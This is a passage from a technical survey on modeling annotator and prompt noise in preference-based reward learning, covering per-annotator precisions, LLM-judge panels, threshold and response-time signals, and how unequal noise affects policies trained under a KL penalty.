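The loss is not jointly convex in precision and gap, even with a single annotator and a single pair. Suppose the annotator prefers the better response with log-odds of 1. A precision of 2 with a gap of 0.5 fits perfectly, as does a precision of 0.5 with a gap of 2, and both have a loss of 0.582. At the midpoint, a precision of 1.25 and a gap of 1.25 give log-odds of 1.56 and a loss of 0.611. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

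One coefficient has to be fixed, because otherwise tripling all the coefficients and dividing θ by 3 would change no probability. The paper rules out such rescaling by setting the coefficient of ψ_0 to 1. This fails if ψ_0 is a weighted sum of the other characteristics, which can happen by accident when every category of age, gender and so on has its own indicator.

The algorithm alternates between a gradient step in θ and a step in c that uses the new θ. The paper proves that the squared error shrinks geometrically until only a statistical error of order 1/n remains, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof requires starting values close to the truth, small steps and a weak interaction between the two sets of parameters. A pooled fit with equal precisions is a reasonable starting point. The published pseudocode omits ψ_0 from both gradients, but an implementation must include it because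 nothing else fixes the scale.

These guarantees apply to a reward with fixed features. But developers usually train all of a reward model's weights together, as Liu and colleagues describe, which makes the reward step nonconvex too. Developers should estimate the precisions, like honesty parameters, on labels that the network has not memorized.

### Precision in the PRISM data

The paper applies the method to PRISM, whose 1,500 annotators scored answers from several language models. The researchers used the first turn of each conversation and treated the higher-scored of two answers as preferred, which gave 42,306 comparisons. They took the reward features from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and estimated coefficients for annotator characteristics, including these:

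| Characteristic | Coefficient | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Aged 45–54 | 0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Aged 35–44 | 0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Located in the United States | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Never married | 0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
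| Unsure whether they use language models directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Each coefficient is a difference in precision from a baseline group, measured in units of the coefficient fixed at 1. The paper concludes that rationality varies substantially with background, but its intervals are probably too narrow. They assume independent comparisons, while PRISM has about 28 comparisons per annotator, many of them built from the same few scores. For a question about differences between people, the effective sample size is closer to the number of annotators, about 1,500, than to the 42,306 comparisons.

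The coefficients could also reflect differences in taste. If older Americans' tastes are closer to the shared reward, the fit will assign them a higher precision, even if younger annotators elsewhere are just as careful. Two people with the same profile always get the same precision, so the model can't identify a careless individual.

The researchers then tested whether uncertainty estimates improve best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Their version picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the chosen answers. Using the lower bound gave a higher score in 17 of 20 comparisons across different values of N and added penalties. For plain best-of-128, the score rose from 244.3 to 249.7.

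These gains don't isolate the benefit of modeling heterogeneity, because both sides of every comparison use the same learned reward, fitted with annotator characteristics, and differ only in whether they subtract a margin for uncertainty. Testing the heterogeneity model would require a third arm that uses a pooled reward.

### Results with language models as judges

Xu and colleagues compare separate precisions with pooling more directly, by simulating 500 datasets for each setting and counting how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores. Coverage stayed near 95% with separate precisions, but with pooling it was too low and fell further as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed while the bias remained. For instance, if the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth 83% of the time. With four times as much data, the same bias is two standard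 errors and coverage falls to 48%, and with 16 times as much, it falls to 2%.

Part of this failure comes from a difference in scale. The true precisions in the simulations have a geometric mean of 1, but the scale of a pooled fit depends on the mix of judges and on the gaps they saw. Its intervals could therefore miss the true scores even if its ranking were perfect.

In a test on real judges, Xu and colleagues pooled two language models that they considered good judges with six that they considered weaker. The estimated precisions ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. On a pair where a judge with a precision of 1 is right 73% of the time, judges with these precisions would be right 51% and 97% of the time. The two judges chosen in advance as good had the highest precisions, 3.511 and 2.914, although one of the other six had a precision of 2.844.

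In this pool, fitting a separate precision for each judge raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. But the reference came from fitting the same judge-aware model to the complete data. The test therefore shows that the model can largely reproduce its own full-data ranking from a poor set of judges, and that it does so better than a pooled fit, but not which ranking is closer to the truth.

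A comparison with human votes is better evidence. Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models, and compared the resulting rankings of 20 models with a ranking fitted to people's votes. The correlation was 0.970 when the judges were pooled and 0.996 when each judge had its own precision. Both correlations are high, and three swaps of neighboring models would be enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.996. Separate precisions also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as Xu and colleagues point out, but its score was 0.728 against 0.725 for the model in second place, and both had intervals of about ±0.21.

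They also report that, in their own dataset of 45 models, fitting separate precisions made the intervals 13.5% narrower. But the scores in that fit were 17% less spread out, so the intervals were slightly wider relative to the differences between models. Interval widths can be compared only when both fits are on the same scale.

A judge's precision can also change with the data. Most judges kept similar precisions across two public datasets, but Llama 4 Scout's was 0.09 on the first and 0.80 on the second. Size also predicted precision poorly. On the first dataset, a judge with 7 billion parameters had a precision of 1.80, and one with about 110 billion had 0.57.

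### Temperatures compared with flips

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) develop almost the same model, called BT-σ, in *Who can we trust?*. Their σ_k is the noise temperature, written τ_k here. The main difference is that their judges are open-weight language models, so they can train on the probability a judge assigns to each answer instead of a yes-or-no choice. They average the probabilities from both response orders to remove position bias.

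They tested eight judges on SummEval, which has 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles, and on Topical-Chat, which has six responses for each of 60 conversations. The table gives each judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over four aspects of quality.

| Method | Judges' labels | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Choices | 0.473 | 0.573 |
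| Crowd-BT | Choices | 0.484 | Not tested |
| BT-σ | Choices | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| Bradley-Terry | Probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ | Probabilities | 0.505 | 0.599 |

Qian and colleagues emphasize that BT-σ beats Crowd-BT, 0.505 to 0.484, but only BT-σ used probabilities in that comparison. When both methods use only choices, they perform practically the same, so this benchmark gives no reason to prefer temperatures to flips. The choices-only comparison is the relevant one for human labels, because human annotators normally provide only choices.

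Separate temperatures improved on plain Bradley-Terry by about 0.01 on SummEval and by 0.01 to 0.03 on Topical-Chat. The gain was less reliable with smaller groups of judges. With five judges on Topical-Chat, BT-σ on choices scored 0.558, lower than plain Bradley-Terry at 0.572. BT-σ on probabilities did slightly better than using human labels to set each judge's temperature, a method that scored 0.502 on SummEval and 0.584 on Topical-Chat.

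The fitted precisions followed the judges' consistency more closely than their accuracy. On SummEval, precision correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle, and at 0.72 with how well the judge's ranking matched human rankings. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only eight judges. A judge that makes consistent mistakes can still have a high precision.

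### When separate precisions are worth estimating

Statisticians have studied the same idea with other noise curves. In the heterogeneous Thurstone models of Jin and co-authors (2020), annotator k prefers i to j with probability F(γ_k(s_i − s_j)), where F can be the normal distribution function, as in Thurstone's original model, or the logistic one used here. The normal curve assigns much lower probability to careless errors when the gap is large. If the two curves have the same slope at a gap of zero, then at a gap where the logistic curve gives an error rate of 0.03%, the normal curve gives less than one in a million. A single careless choice of a much worse response can therefore distort a normal fit far more, so the logistic curve is the safer default.

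Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use these models to combine human comparisons into a ranking, which then corrects a predictive model's scores. They prove that when annotators' precisions differ, estimating a precision for each annotator gives more efficient scores than assuming one for all. Their formula for the uncertainty also accounts for the information about the scores that is lost by estimating the precisions from the same data. The proof is for large samples, where the gain outweighs this loss, but with few labels it may not.

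Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, studies this trade-off for judges who rate each item on a scale. The method estimates a precision for every judge and quality dimension, along with thresholds that describe how generously each judge rates. For items near a judge's thresholds, the judge's influence grows with the square of their precision, as it does for close pairs in the comparison model. Ahn proves that the number of items needed to beat a simple average is inversely proportional to the square of the spread in judges' reliability, so halving the spread quadruples the number of items needed.

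Ahn also tested a version for comparisons on 100 random pools of five judges, deriving each judge's choices from their ratings. These are the correlations with human ratings, with 50 items and with all items:

| Data | Bradley-Terry | Separate precisions | Pairwise AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 50 items | 0.521 | 0.536 | 0.538 |
| SummEval, all | 0.543 | 0.557 | 0.558 |
| Topical-Chat, 50 items | 0.708 | 0.719 | 0.721 |
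| Topical-Chat, all | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| WMT22 translations, 50 items | 0.444 | 0.445 | 0.449 |
| WMT22 translations, all | 0.359 | 0.349 | 0.363 |

Pairwise AGORA adds an optional tie threshold and an optional penalty on the precisions, and uses held-out choices to decide whether to include them. It does only slightly better than ordinary separate precisions. On the full translation data, separate precisions did worse than plain Bradley-Terry, so it is worth checking whether they improve the fit on held-out labels.

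### Shrinking estimates for annotators with few labels

An annotator who has labeled 20 pairs may have got all of them right by luck, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of their precision infinite. Another may have got half of them right, which makes the estimate zero. In Xu and colleagues' data, as with Crowd-BT, spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges made the ranking worse.

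The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the group mean. The developer adds a penalty to the loss,

Σ_k (α_k − μ)²/(2s²),

where μ is the mean log precision and s is its typical spread across annotators. This is equivalent to assuming that log precisions follow a normal distribution. An annotator with no labels gets the typical precision e^μ, and the labels gradually take over as they accumulate.

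The table assumes a known gap of 1 for every pair, a typical precision of 1, and s = 0.7, which puts most annotators' precision within a factor of two of the typical value.

| Share correct | No shrinkage | Shrunk, 20 labels | Shrunk, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.87 | 2.16 |
| 100% | Infinite | 3.3 | 5.8 |

For a typical annotator, the penalty carries about as much information as ten labels. It hardly affects the fitted temperature of someone with hundreds of labels, but it prevents a few lucky or unlucky early labels from giving an annotator enormous influence or none.

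The developer can choose s by comparing a few values on held-out labels. Fitting s with the other parameters by minimizing the training loss, including the normal distribution's log s term, doesn't work. The loss can then fall without limit as s approaches zero and all precisions become equal, as they are under pooling.

The target of the shrinkage also matters. The penalty in AGORA pulls precision toward zero, which stops the precision of a nearly deterministic judge from growing without limit. A strong penalty would mean ignoring a new annotator's labels until there were enough to show that the annotator was reliable, whereas shrinking toward the mean treats new annotators as typical. If teams differ in training, the mean of the annotator's own team is a better target than the overall mean. Characteristics like those in the PRISM study could also supply the target. A careful annotator from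 a group with a low average would then start with too low a precision estimate, but their own labels would correct it.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Like the Dawid-Skene model, all of these models assume independent errors, an assumption that language-model judges with similar training can easily violate. If several judges share a bias, the fitted scores move toward it. Those judges then agree better with the scores, which raises their estimated precision and moves the scores further toward the bias.

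Suppose five annotators judge the same close pairs, in which quality and length vary independently and by the same amount. Three are language models that weight quality and length equally, and two are people who judge only quality. All five are equally sensitive to quality, and the true reward gives length no weight. A pooled fit gives length 0.60 times the weight of quality. Fitting a separate precision for each annotator, which is meant to correct for unequal reliability, makes the learned reward worse by raising this ratio to 0.72. It also estimates the language models to be 1.7 times as precise as the people.

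Ahn checked pools that contained two judges from the same family, such as GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and AGORA still beat the simple average in 96% of them. This is reassuring about small overlaps in training, but only two of the five judges were related, so the check doesn't cover pools where related judges are the majority. Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work and recommend panels drawn from several model families. Qian and colleagues call correlated errors a fundamental limitation, because without known answers no method can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

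A developer can at least look for signs of correlated errors in the residuals y − p, the differences between the labels and the fitted model's predicted probabilities. If the judges' errors are independent, two judges' residuals on the same pairs should be roughly uncorrelated. Three judges whose residuals have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent judges.

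One remedy is to give each family of models a single vote. In the example, this reduces the weight on length from 0.72 to 0.41 times the weight on quality. Removing the rest of the bias requires evidence from outside the panel, such as expert-checked gold questions in which the better answer is the shorter one.

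## When noise varies by prompt

Overlap between annotators reveals their relative precisions, but prompts have no such overlap because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A prompt's temperature τ(x) therefore affects the labels only through the ratio Δ/τ(x), where Δ is the utility gap between two responses. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* points out that multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same factor does not change any choice probability. This factor can differ from prompt to prompt, and no number of labels determines it.

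### What the labels leave open

If annotators choose the better response 73% of the time, a gap of 1 at τ = 1 and a gap of 2 at τ = 2 fit equally well. Data from more careful annotators doesn't distinguish the two cases, because someone with twice the precision would choose the better response 88% of the time in both. Comparing more responses to the same prompt doesn't distinguish them either. It may show that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but doubling all of the prompt's gaps along with its temperature leaves every choice probability the same.

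A close call between good responses can produce the same labels as an important difference that is hard to see. For example, one prompt might ask for a birthday message, and one of two good drafts is slightly warmer. Another might ask whether two medicines are safe together, and one answer leaves out a dangerous interaction that annotators often miss. If annotators split 60 to 40 on both pairs, the learned reward gap is 0.41 for both. That may be about right for the birthday message but far too small for the medicines.

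A method that uses only disagreement has to assume one of these readings. Huang and colleagues, for example, argue that treating high-disagreement pairs like unanimous ones makes models overfit to inconsistent supervision. Down-weighting such pairs does little harm if they are close calls, but it weakens the little evidence the labels provide if the pairs contain errors that only some annotators notice.

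### Models with item difficulty

Some crowdsourcing models do estimate how hard each item is, which might seem to solve the problem. The best known is GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More* for labeling images. In GLAD, the log-odds that annotator k labels item i correctly are

α_k β_i,

where α_k is the annotator's skill and 1/β_i is the item's difficulty. A negative skill describes someone who tends to give the wrong label. As in the Dawid-Skene model, an EM algorithm estimates the true labels together with the other parameters.

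For a pair of responses, β_i corresponds to the size of the gap divided by the prompt's temperature. GLAD would therefore assign the same difficulty to the birthday message and the medicines. Skill and difficulty also share an arbitrary scale. Whitehill and colleagues set it by placing normal priors on α and log β, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

GLAD is still useful for finding the right label. In one simulation, 50 annotators labeled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone labeled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad annotators 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper reports 25 good annotators for every bad one, but majority voting would then make almost no errors, so the ratio was probably the reverse.

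In a test on real data, annotators judged whether each of 160 photographs showed a genuine smile. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for majority voting, a difference of ten images.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use a related model to estimate when a panel of language-model judges is likely to be wrong about a particular item. They take each judge's log-odds from the probabilities it assigns to the two verdicts, and model them as

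a_j q_i + b_j + effects of the judging conditions + noise.

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on item i, a_j is how strongly judge j responds to it, and b_j is that judge's general leaning. The conditions include the order of the answers and the wording of the rubric. Penalties pull a_j toward 1 and q_i toward 0, which keeps their scale from drifting.

The risk score, called SCUR, combines up to three signals:

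- how close the panel's predicted preference is to an even split;
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its probability departs from a prediction based on the other judges;
- how much the preference moves when the judging conditions change.

Each signal becomes a percentile relative to a set of unlabeled items. SCUR is 1 minus the geometric mean of (1 − percentile) across the signals, so percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk of 0.79.

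Ba and colleagues measured how often the panel's majority verdict was wrong, both overall and in the half of items with the lowest estimated risk. They compared SCUR with predictive entropy, which uses only the panel's average probability.

| Benchmark | All items | Safest half, predictive entropy | Safest half, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 22.9% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
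| MMLU | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.0% | 16.0% |

The last two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their figures are uncertain. SCUR also separated right from wrong verdicts better than the other methods when at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one Chatbot Arena example, all the judges chose the wrong answer, but their preferences were unusually sensitive to answer order. Errors that all the judges make under every condition can still receive a low risk score, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low score as a guarantee.

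A high score can also reflect a close call rather than an important difference. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% by 12 points but a probability of 95% by only 2, so close calls look sensitive to conditions even when nothing important is at stake. A developer can use SCUR to choose which items to send to a human reviewer, who then has to judge how much the difference matters.

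### Judgments against fixed thresholds

To recover the scale, a developer needs information other than comparisons. One option is to ask annotators whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. If these two standards mean the same thing on every prompt, the distance between them can serve as a common unit.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves this for a Gaussian reward model, in which a response's perceived utility follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. With Φ for the normal distribution function, annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

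Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

As before, comparisons leave the shift and scale undetermined. Now let t₁ and t₂ be the two thresholds, with t₁ below t₂. The response exceeds threshold t_k with probability q_k = Φ((r − t_k)/s). Writing z_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k), the two equations have one solution:

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂),
r = t₁ + s z₁.

The table shows two prompts on which annotators prefer the better response 76% of the time. The thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "excellent".

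| Response | Mean r | Noise s | Judged acceptable | Judged excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 1.5 | 1 | 93% | 31% |
| Prompt 1, worse | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 7% |
| Prompt 2, better | 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| Prompt 2, worse | 0 | 2 | 50% | 16% |

The comparisons don't distinguish these prompts, but the threshold judgments show that the gap is 1 on the first and 2 on the second. A single threshold would not be enough, because multiplying the noise and every mean's distance from the threshold by the same factor would leave every probability unchanged.

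The result depends on the thresholds staying fixed. If annotators' thresholds for a hard prompt are 4 apart and the analyst assumes 2, the estimated gaps and noise on that prompt will be half their true size. The result also requires the threshold judgments to contain the same noise as the comparisons.

The paper adds a guarantee for finite data under four further assumptions. The responses judged against thresholds must resemble those in the comparisons. The true r and log s must be bounded, smooth functions of the response's features, and the fitted functions must be able to approximate them. The number of fitted parameters must grow more slowly than the smaller of the two datasets. The error then shrinks like n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, α measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With α = 2 and 1,000 features, halving the error would take 2⁵⁰²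 times as much data, so we can learn little from the guarantee about reward models built on large networks.

For the experiments, the researchers did not collect threshold judgments from people. They scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek models, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of the scores. They then trained reward models on datasets with several annotations per pair. This table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better response, for models with 3 billion parameters:

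| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Gaussian, no thresholds | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian, Skywork thresholds | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds | 80.4% | 83.8% |

On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the gains were smaller, and after training on MultiPref, plain Bradley-Terry (59.3%) beat the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds (58.2%). In tests with a smaller network, half of the threshold labels gave most of the benefit on RewardBench. Thresholds also improved policies trained on the rewards, as scored by another reward model. The policy trained on the Gaussian reward without thresholds soon got worse during training, while with thresholds it stayed stable.

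These results show that the extra labels help, but not that they help by recovering the scale. The labels carry knowledge from a strong outside model, and none of the three baselines received them. The outside model's scores also lack the human noise that the theorem assumes. In a simulation, which gives more direct evidence, the method recovered both the true means and variances, while models fitted only to preferences did not.

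### Ratings and stated strength

A five-point rating works like four thresholds. The extra thresholds allow a partial check, because the relative distances between them should be the same on every prompt. But if annotators stretch the whole scale on some prompts, the relative distances don't change and the check doesn't detect it. Repeated ratings in PRISM showed that individual ratings can also be unstable.

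Many projects ask annotators whether the chosen response is slightly or much better. Suppose annotators say "much better" whenever they perceive a difference of more than 2. The two explanations of 73% agreement then predict different answers:

| Answer | Gap 1, τ = 1 | Gap 2, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response is much better | 27% | 50% |
| Better response is slightly better | 46% | 23% |
| Worse response is slightly better | 22% | 15% |
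| Worse response is much better | 5% | 12% |

Strong opinions in both directions thus suggest a noisy prompt. This inference holds only if annotators report the difference they perceive without discounting it for uncertainty. Annotators who know they can't judge medical advice may say "slightly better" because they are unsure, and their ratings will then look like those for two responses of similar quality.

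*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* analyzes when strength labels can determine a prompt's noise scale, q. It assigns each strength label a known margin m in units of reward, and each comparison a score of (Δ − m)/q, where Δ is the unknown reward gap between the two responses. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, all with a margin of 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves −1/q, which determines q. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, the result is zero and q remains unknown. In general, the scores determine q unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

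Such numbers always exist for a single comparison, so one comparison cannot determine the scale. Most prompts in the paper's training data have only one distinct pair. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but real data contain only choices and strength labels.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times may show how large a gap is. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the utility gap, with random fluctuations. The annotator decides when the evidence reaches H in favor of one response or −H in favor of the other. On average, the final evidence equals the gap times the decision time, which gives

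gap = H × (mean choice)/(mean time),

where a choice counts as 1 for the first response and −1 for the second.

This relation holds whatever the size of the fluctuations, so it can separate the gap from the noise if H, the amount of evidence annotators require, is fixed. With 73% agreement, the mean choice is 0.46. For H = 1, a gap of 1 then implies a mean time of 0.46 units, and a gap of 2 implies 0.23. H supplies the missing scale, so it must be the same on both prompts. The comparison fails if annotators require more evidence for medical questions than for birthday messages.

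Sawarni and colleagues also fix the size of the fluctuations, so in their model choices alone determine the gap, and they use response times to estimate it more precisely. Their variance formulas for linear rewards imply that recording response times improves precision as much as collecting about 1.2 times as many labels on pairs with 73% agreement, 1.8 times as many at 88%, and 34 times as many at 99.75%. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong. In a related setting, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model cannot always adapt to new people's rewards from binary labels alone, but can if it also receives response times.

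Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, need weaker assumptions. They assume only that larger perceived differences lead to faster choices and, for the result used here, that the noise is symmetric. A perceived difference is then as likely to fall below zero as to exceed twice the true gap. With 73% agreement, each happens 27% of the time, so the perceived difference exceeded twice the gap in the fastest 37% (0.27/0.73) of choices for the better response. The time at this 37th percentile therefore depends on the gap and not on the noise. If two pairs both have 73% agreement, the one with the shorter 37th-percentile time has the larger gap.

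Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove this for pairs that share an option. Extending the result to pairs from different prompts requires perceived difference to relate to response time in the same way on both prompts, which is doubtful for text. If an annotator spends 30 seconds reading and 10 seconds deciding, and the analyst counts all 40 as decision time, the drift-diffusion formula gives a quarter of the true gap. Sawarni and colleagues design their loss to tolerate small errors in the assumed reading time, but they note that in language tasks reading time may depend on the text.

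*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times on real language data. The method ranks comparisons by a signal of preference strength, such as response time, within groups where that signal should be comparable, such as one annotator's work. It then trains the reward gaps to follow the ranking. In simulations, it matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because annotators also had to enter strength ratings and justifications, which lengthened the recorded times.

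Two other signals did better than response times on RewardBench 2. Stated strength raised accuracy over Bradley-Terry by 0.6 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant gain, and agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. However, agreement measures the ratio of gap to noise, so it cannot separate the two.

### Differences that annotators do not notice

Ratings, strength labels and response times all depend on what annotators perceive. If they overlook the dangerous interaction between the medicines, they may rate both answers as excellent, label the difference slight and take as long as they would to choose between two similar answers. The models above would then estimate a small gap with ordinary noise. The developer can learn that the difference matters only from someone who recognizes the interaction.

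Suppose ordinary annotators choose the better response 73% of the time on both everyday and medical prompts, while experts do so 73% of the time on everyday prompts and 95% on medical ones. If the experts are equally precise on both kinds of prompt, with τ = 1, the typical reward gaps are about 1 and 3, so the ordinary annotators' temperatures are also about 1 and 3. If the experts find medical prompts harder too, the true gap there is even larger. Telling 95% from 73% takes about 18 expert labels at the error rates used for gold questions, so the developer has to pool prompts of the same kind.

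Without expert labels, the developer can estimate what annotators are likely to know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback can be expected to match their true values. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models gave more weight to important features such as factuality than existing methods did.

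This kind of adjustment uses an estimate of annotators' precision that doesn't come from the labels. If annotators choose the more accurate medical answer 62% of the time, and the developer assumes that their precision is 0.5, the estimated reward gap is 1. If their precision is really 1, the true gap is 0.5 and the adjustment has doubled it. The adjustment should put more weight on factuality when annotators are poor at checking facts, but whether the new weight is right depends on the estimate of their knowledge. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* extends the idea to evaluators' beliefs about what an AI system has done, and examines when the feedback remains ambiguous even with a model of those beliefs.

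### Linking prompts through shared features

The developer can also assume that a feature has the same value on different prompts. If annotators prefer the response that is one unit more accurate in 73% of comparisons on coding prompts and 62% on medical prompts, the log-odds are 1 and 0.5. If accuracy is worth the same on both, the medical prompts have twice the temperature. If the temperatures are equal, accuracy is worth half as much on medical prompts. The labels fit both explanations, and a neural reward model that reads the prompt can learn either.

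*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* also links prompts, using a small network that predicts the noise scale from features of the prompt. The researchers train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each policy to score the remaining fifth. They then fit the network to the differences between these scores and the margins from the strength labels. The network can only predict scales between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1, and a penalty pulls its predictions toward 1.

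These constraints keep the estimates stable, but they do not ensure that the network measures annotator noise. The paper warns that the fitted scale may also reflect errors in the auxiliary policies. It proves that two prompts can get different scales solely because response lengths vary more for one than for the other. It also proves that dividing each response's score by its length removes this effect in a controlled setting.

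A developer with no outside evidence would learn more from a sensitivity check than from a single fitted temperature. For the medical prompts, the developer could fit the reward with τ fixed at 1, 2 and 4 times its value on other prompts. These fits can match the labels equally well, so any decision that changes between them depends on the assumed temperature. Expert labels would be most useful on the prompts where the decision changes.

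## What unequal noise does to a policy trained under a KL penalty

Labels alone cannot determine a prompt's noise temperature τ(x), but the temperature affects the trained policy even if no one estimates it. The learned reward is u/τ(x) plus a constant, so in the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient λ, utility is divided by λτ(x). The product λτ(x) is the prompt's *effective KL coefficient*. The policy therefore moves farther from the reference policy on prompts with clean labels than on prompts with noisy ones.

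### An example with two prompts

Suppose two prompts each have two responses, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. The better response to each prompt has a utility 1 higher than the other, and λ is 0.5. Annotators have a temperature of 0.5 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the temperature were 1 on both. KL divergence is in nats.

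| Prompt | Learned gap | Effective KL coefficient | Probability of the better response | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, τ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.603 |
| Noisy, τ = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| Average of the two | | | 0.857 | 0.357 |
| Both at τ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |

With unequal noise, the policy departs further from the reference policy on average and still picks the better response less often.

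Retuning λ does not help, because λ divides both learned reward gaps by the same number. The log-odds on the clean prompt are four times those on the noisy one whatever the value of λ.

| λ | Clean prompt | Noisy prompt | Average | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.563 | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.840 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.857 | 0.357 |
| 0.415 | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.881 | 0.400 |

At the same KL as in the evenly labeled case, the average probability is 0.840 instead of 0.881, and reaching 0.881 takes 0.400 nats instead of 0.328. The excess KL is on the clean prompt, where raising the probability by another percentage point adds about 0.04 nats, compared with 0.01 on the noisy prompt. KL coefficients of 1 on the clean prompt and 0.25 on the noisy one would restore 0.881 on both, but the developer has to know the ratio of the temperatures to choose them.

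If the penalty is fairly heavy, the KL divergence on a prompt is approximately Var(u)/(2λ²τ(x)²) and the gain in utility is approximately Var(u)/(λτ(x)), where Var(u) is the variance of utility across the reference policy's responses. Doubling a prompt's temperature therefore halves the gain and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter.

Rewards on noisy prompts are less certain, but a heavier penalty on those prompts is a poor way to account for this because it does not lessen as labels accumulate. With 10,000 labels on the noisy prompt, the standard error of the learned gap is only 0.02, yet the policy still picks the better response just 73% of the time. That restraint is appropriate if the two responses really are close in quality, but this cannot be determined from the labels.

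Differences between annotators have the same effect when each team labels its own kind of prompt. If a careful team labels coding prompts and a hurried one labels medical prompts, the policy will change more on coding, even if both have the same room for improvement.

### Pair accuracy and best-of-n do not change

Common tests of reward models, such as pair accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score), do not detect this problem. Dividing all of a prompt's rewards by the same positive number changes the size of each gap but not its sign, so the accuracy stays the same. In the example, the learned reward ranks both pairs correctly and would have 100% accuracy.

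Best-of-n sampling is also unaffected, because it depends only on which of n responses to a prompt has the highest reward. In the example, best-of-3 returns the better response unless all three samples are the worse one, so its success rate is 87.5% on both prompts, at a KL of 0.316. It therefore outperforms the trained policy and stays closer to the reference policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* the more general result that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

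This protection fails when a developer compares rewards across prompts. For instance, a filter that keeps only pairs with a learned reward gap above 1 would keep the pair from the clean prompt and drop the pair from the noisy one, although both have the same utility gap.

### Reward normalization

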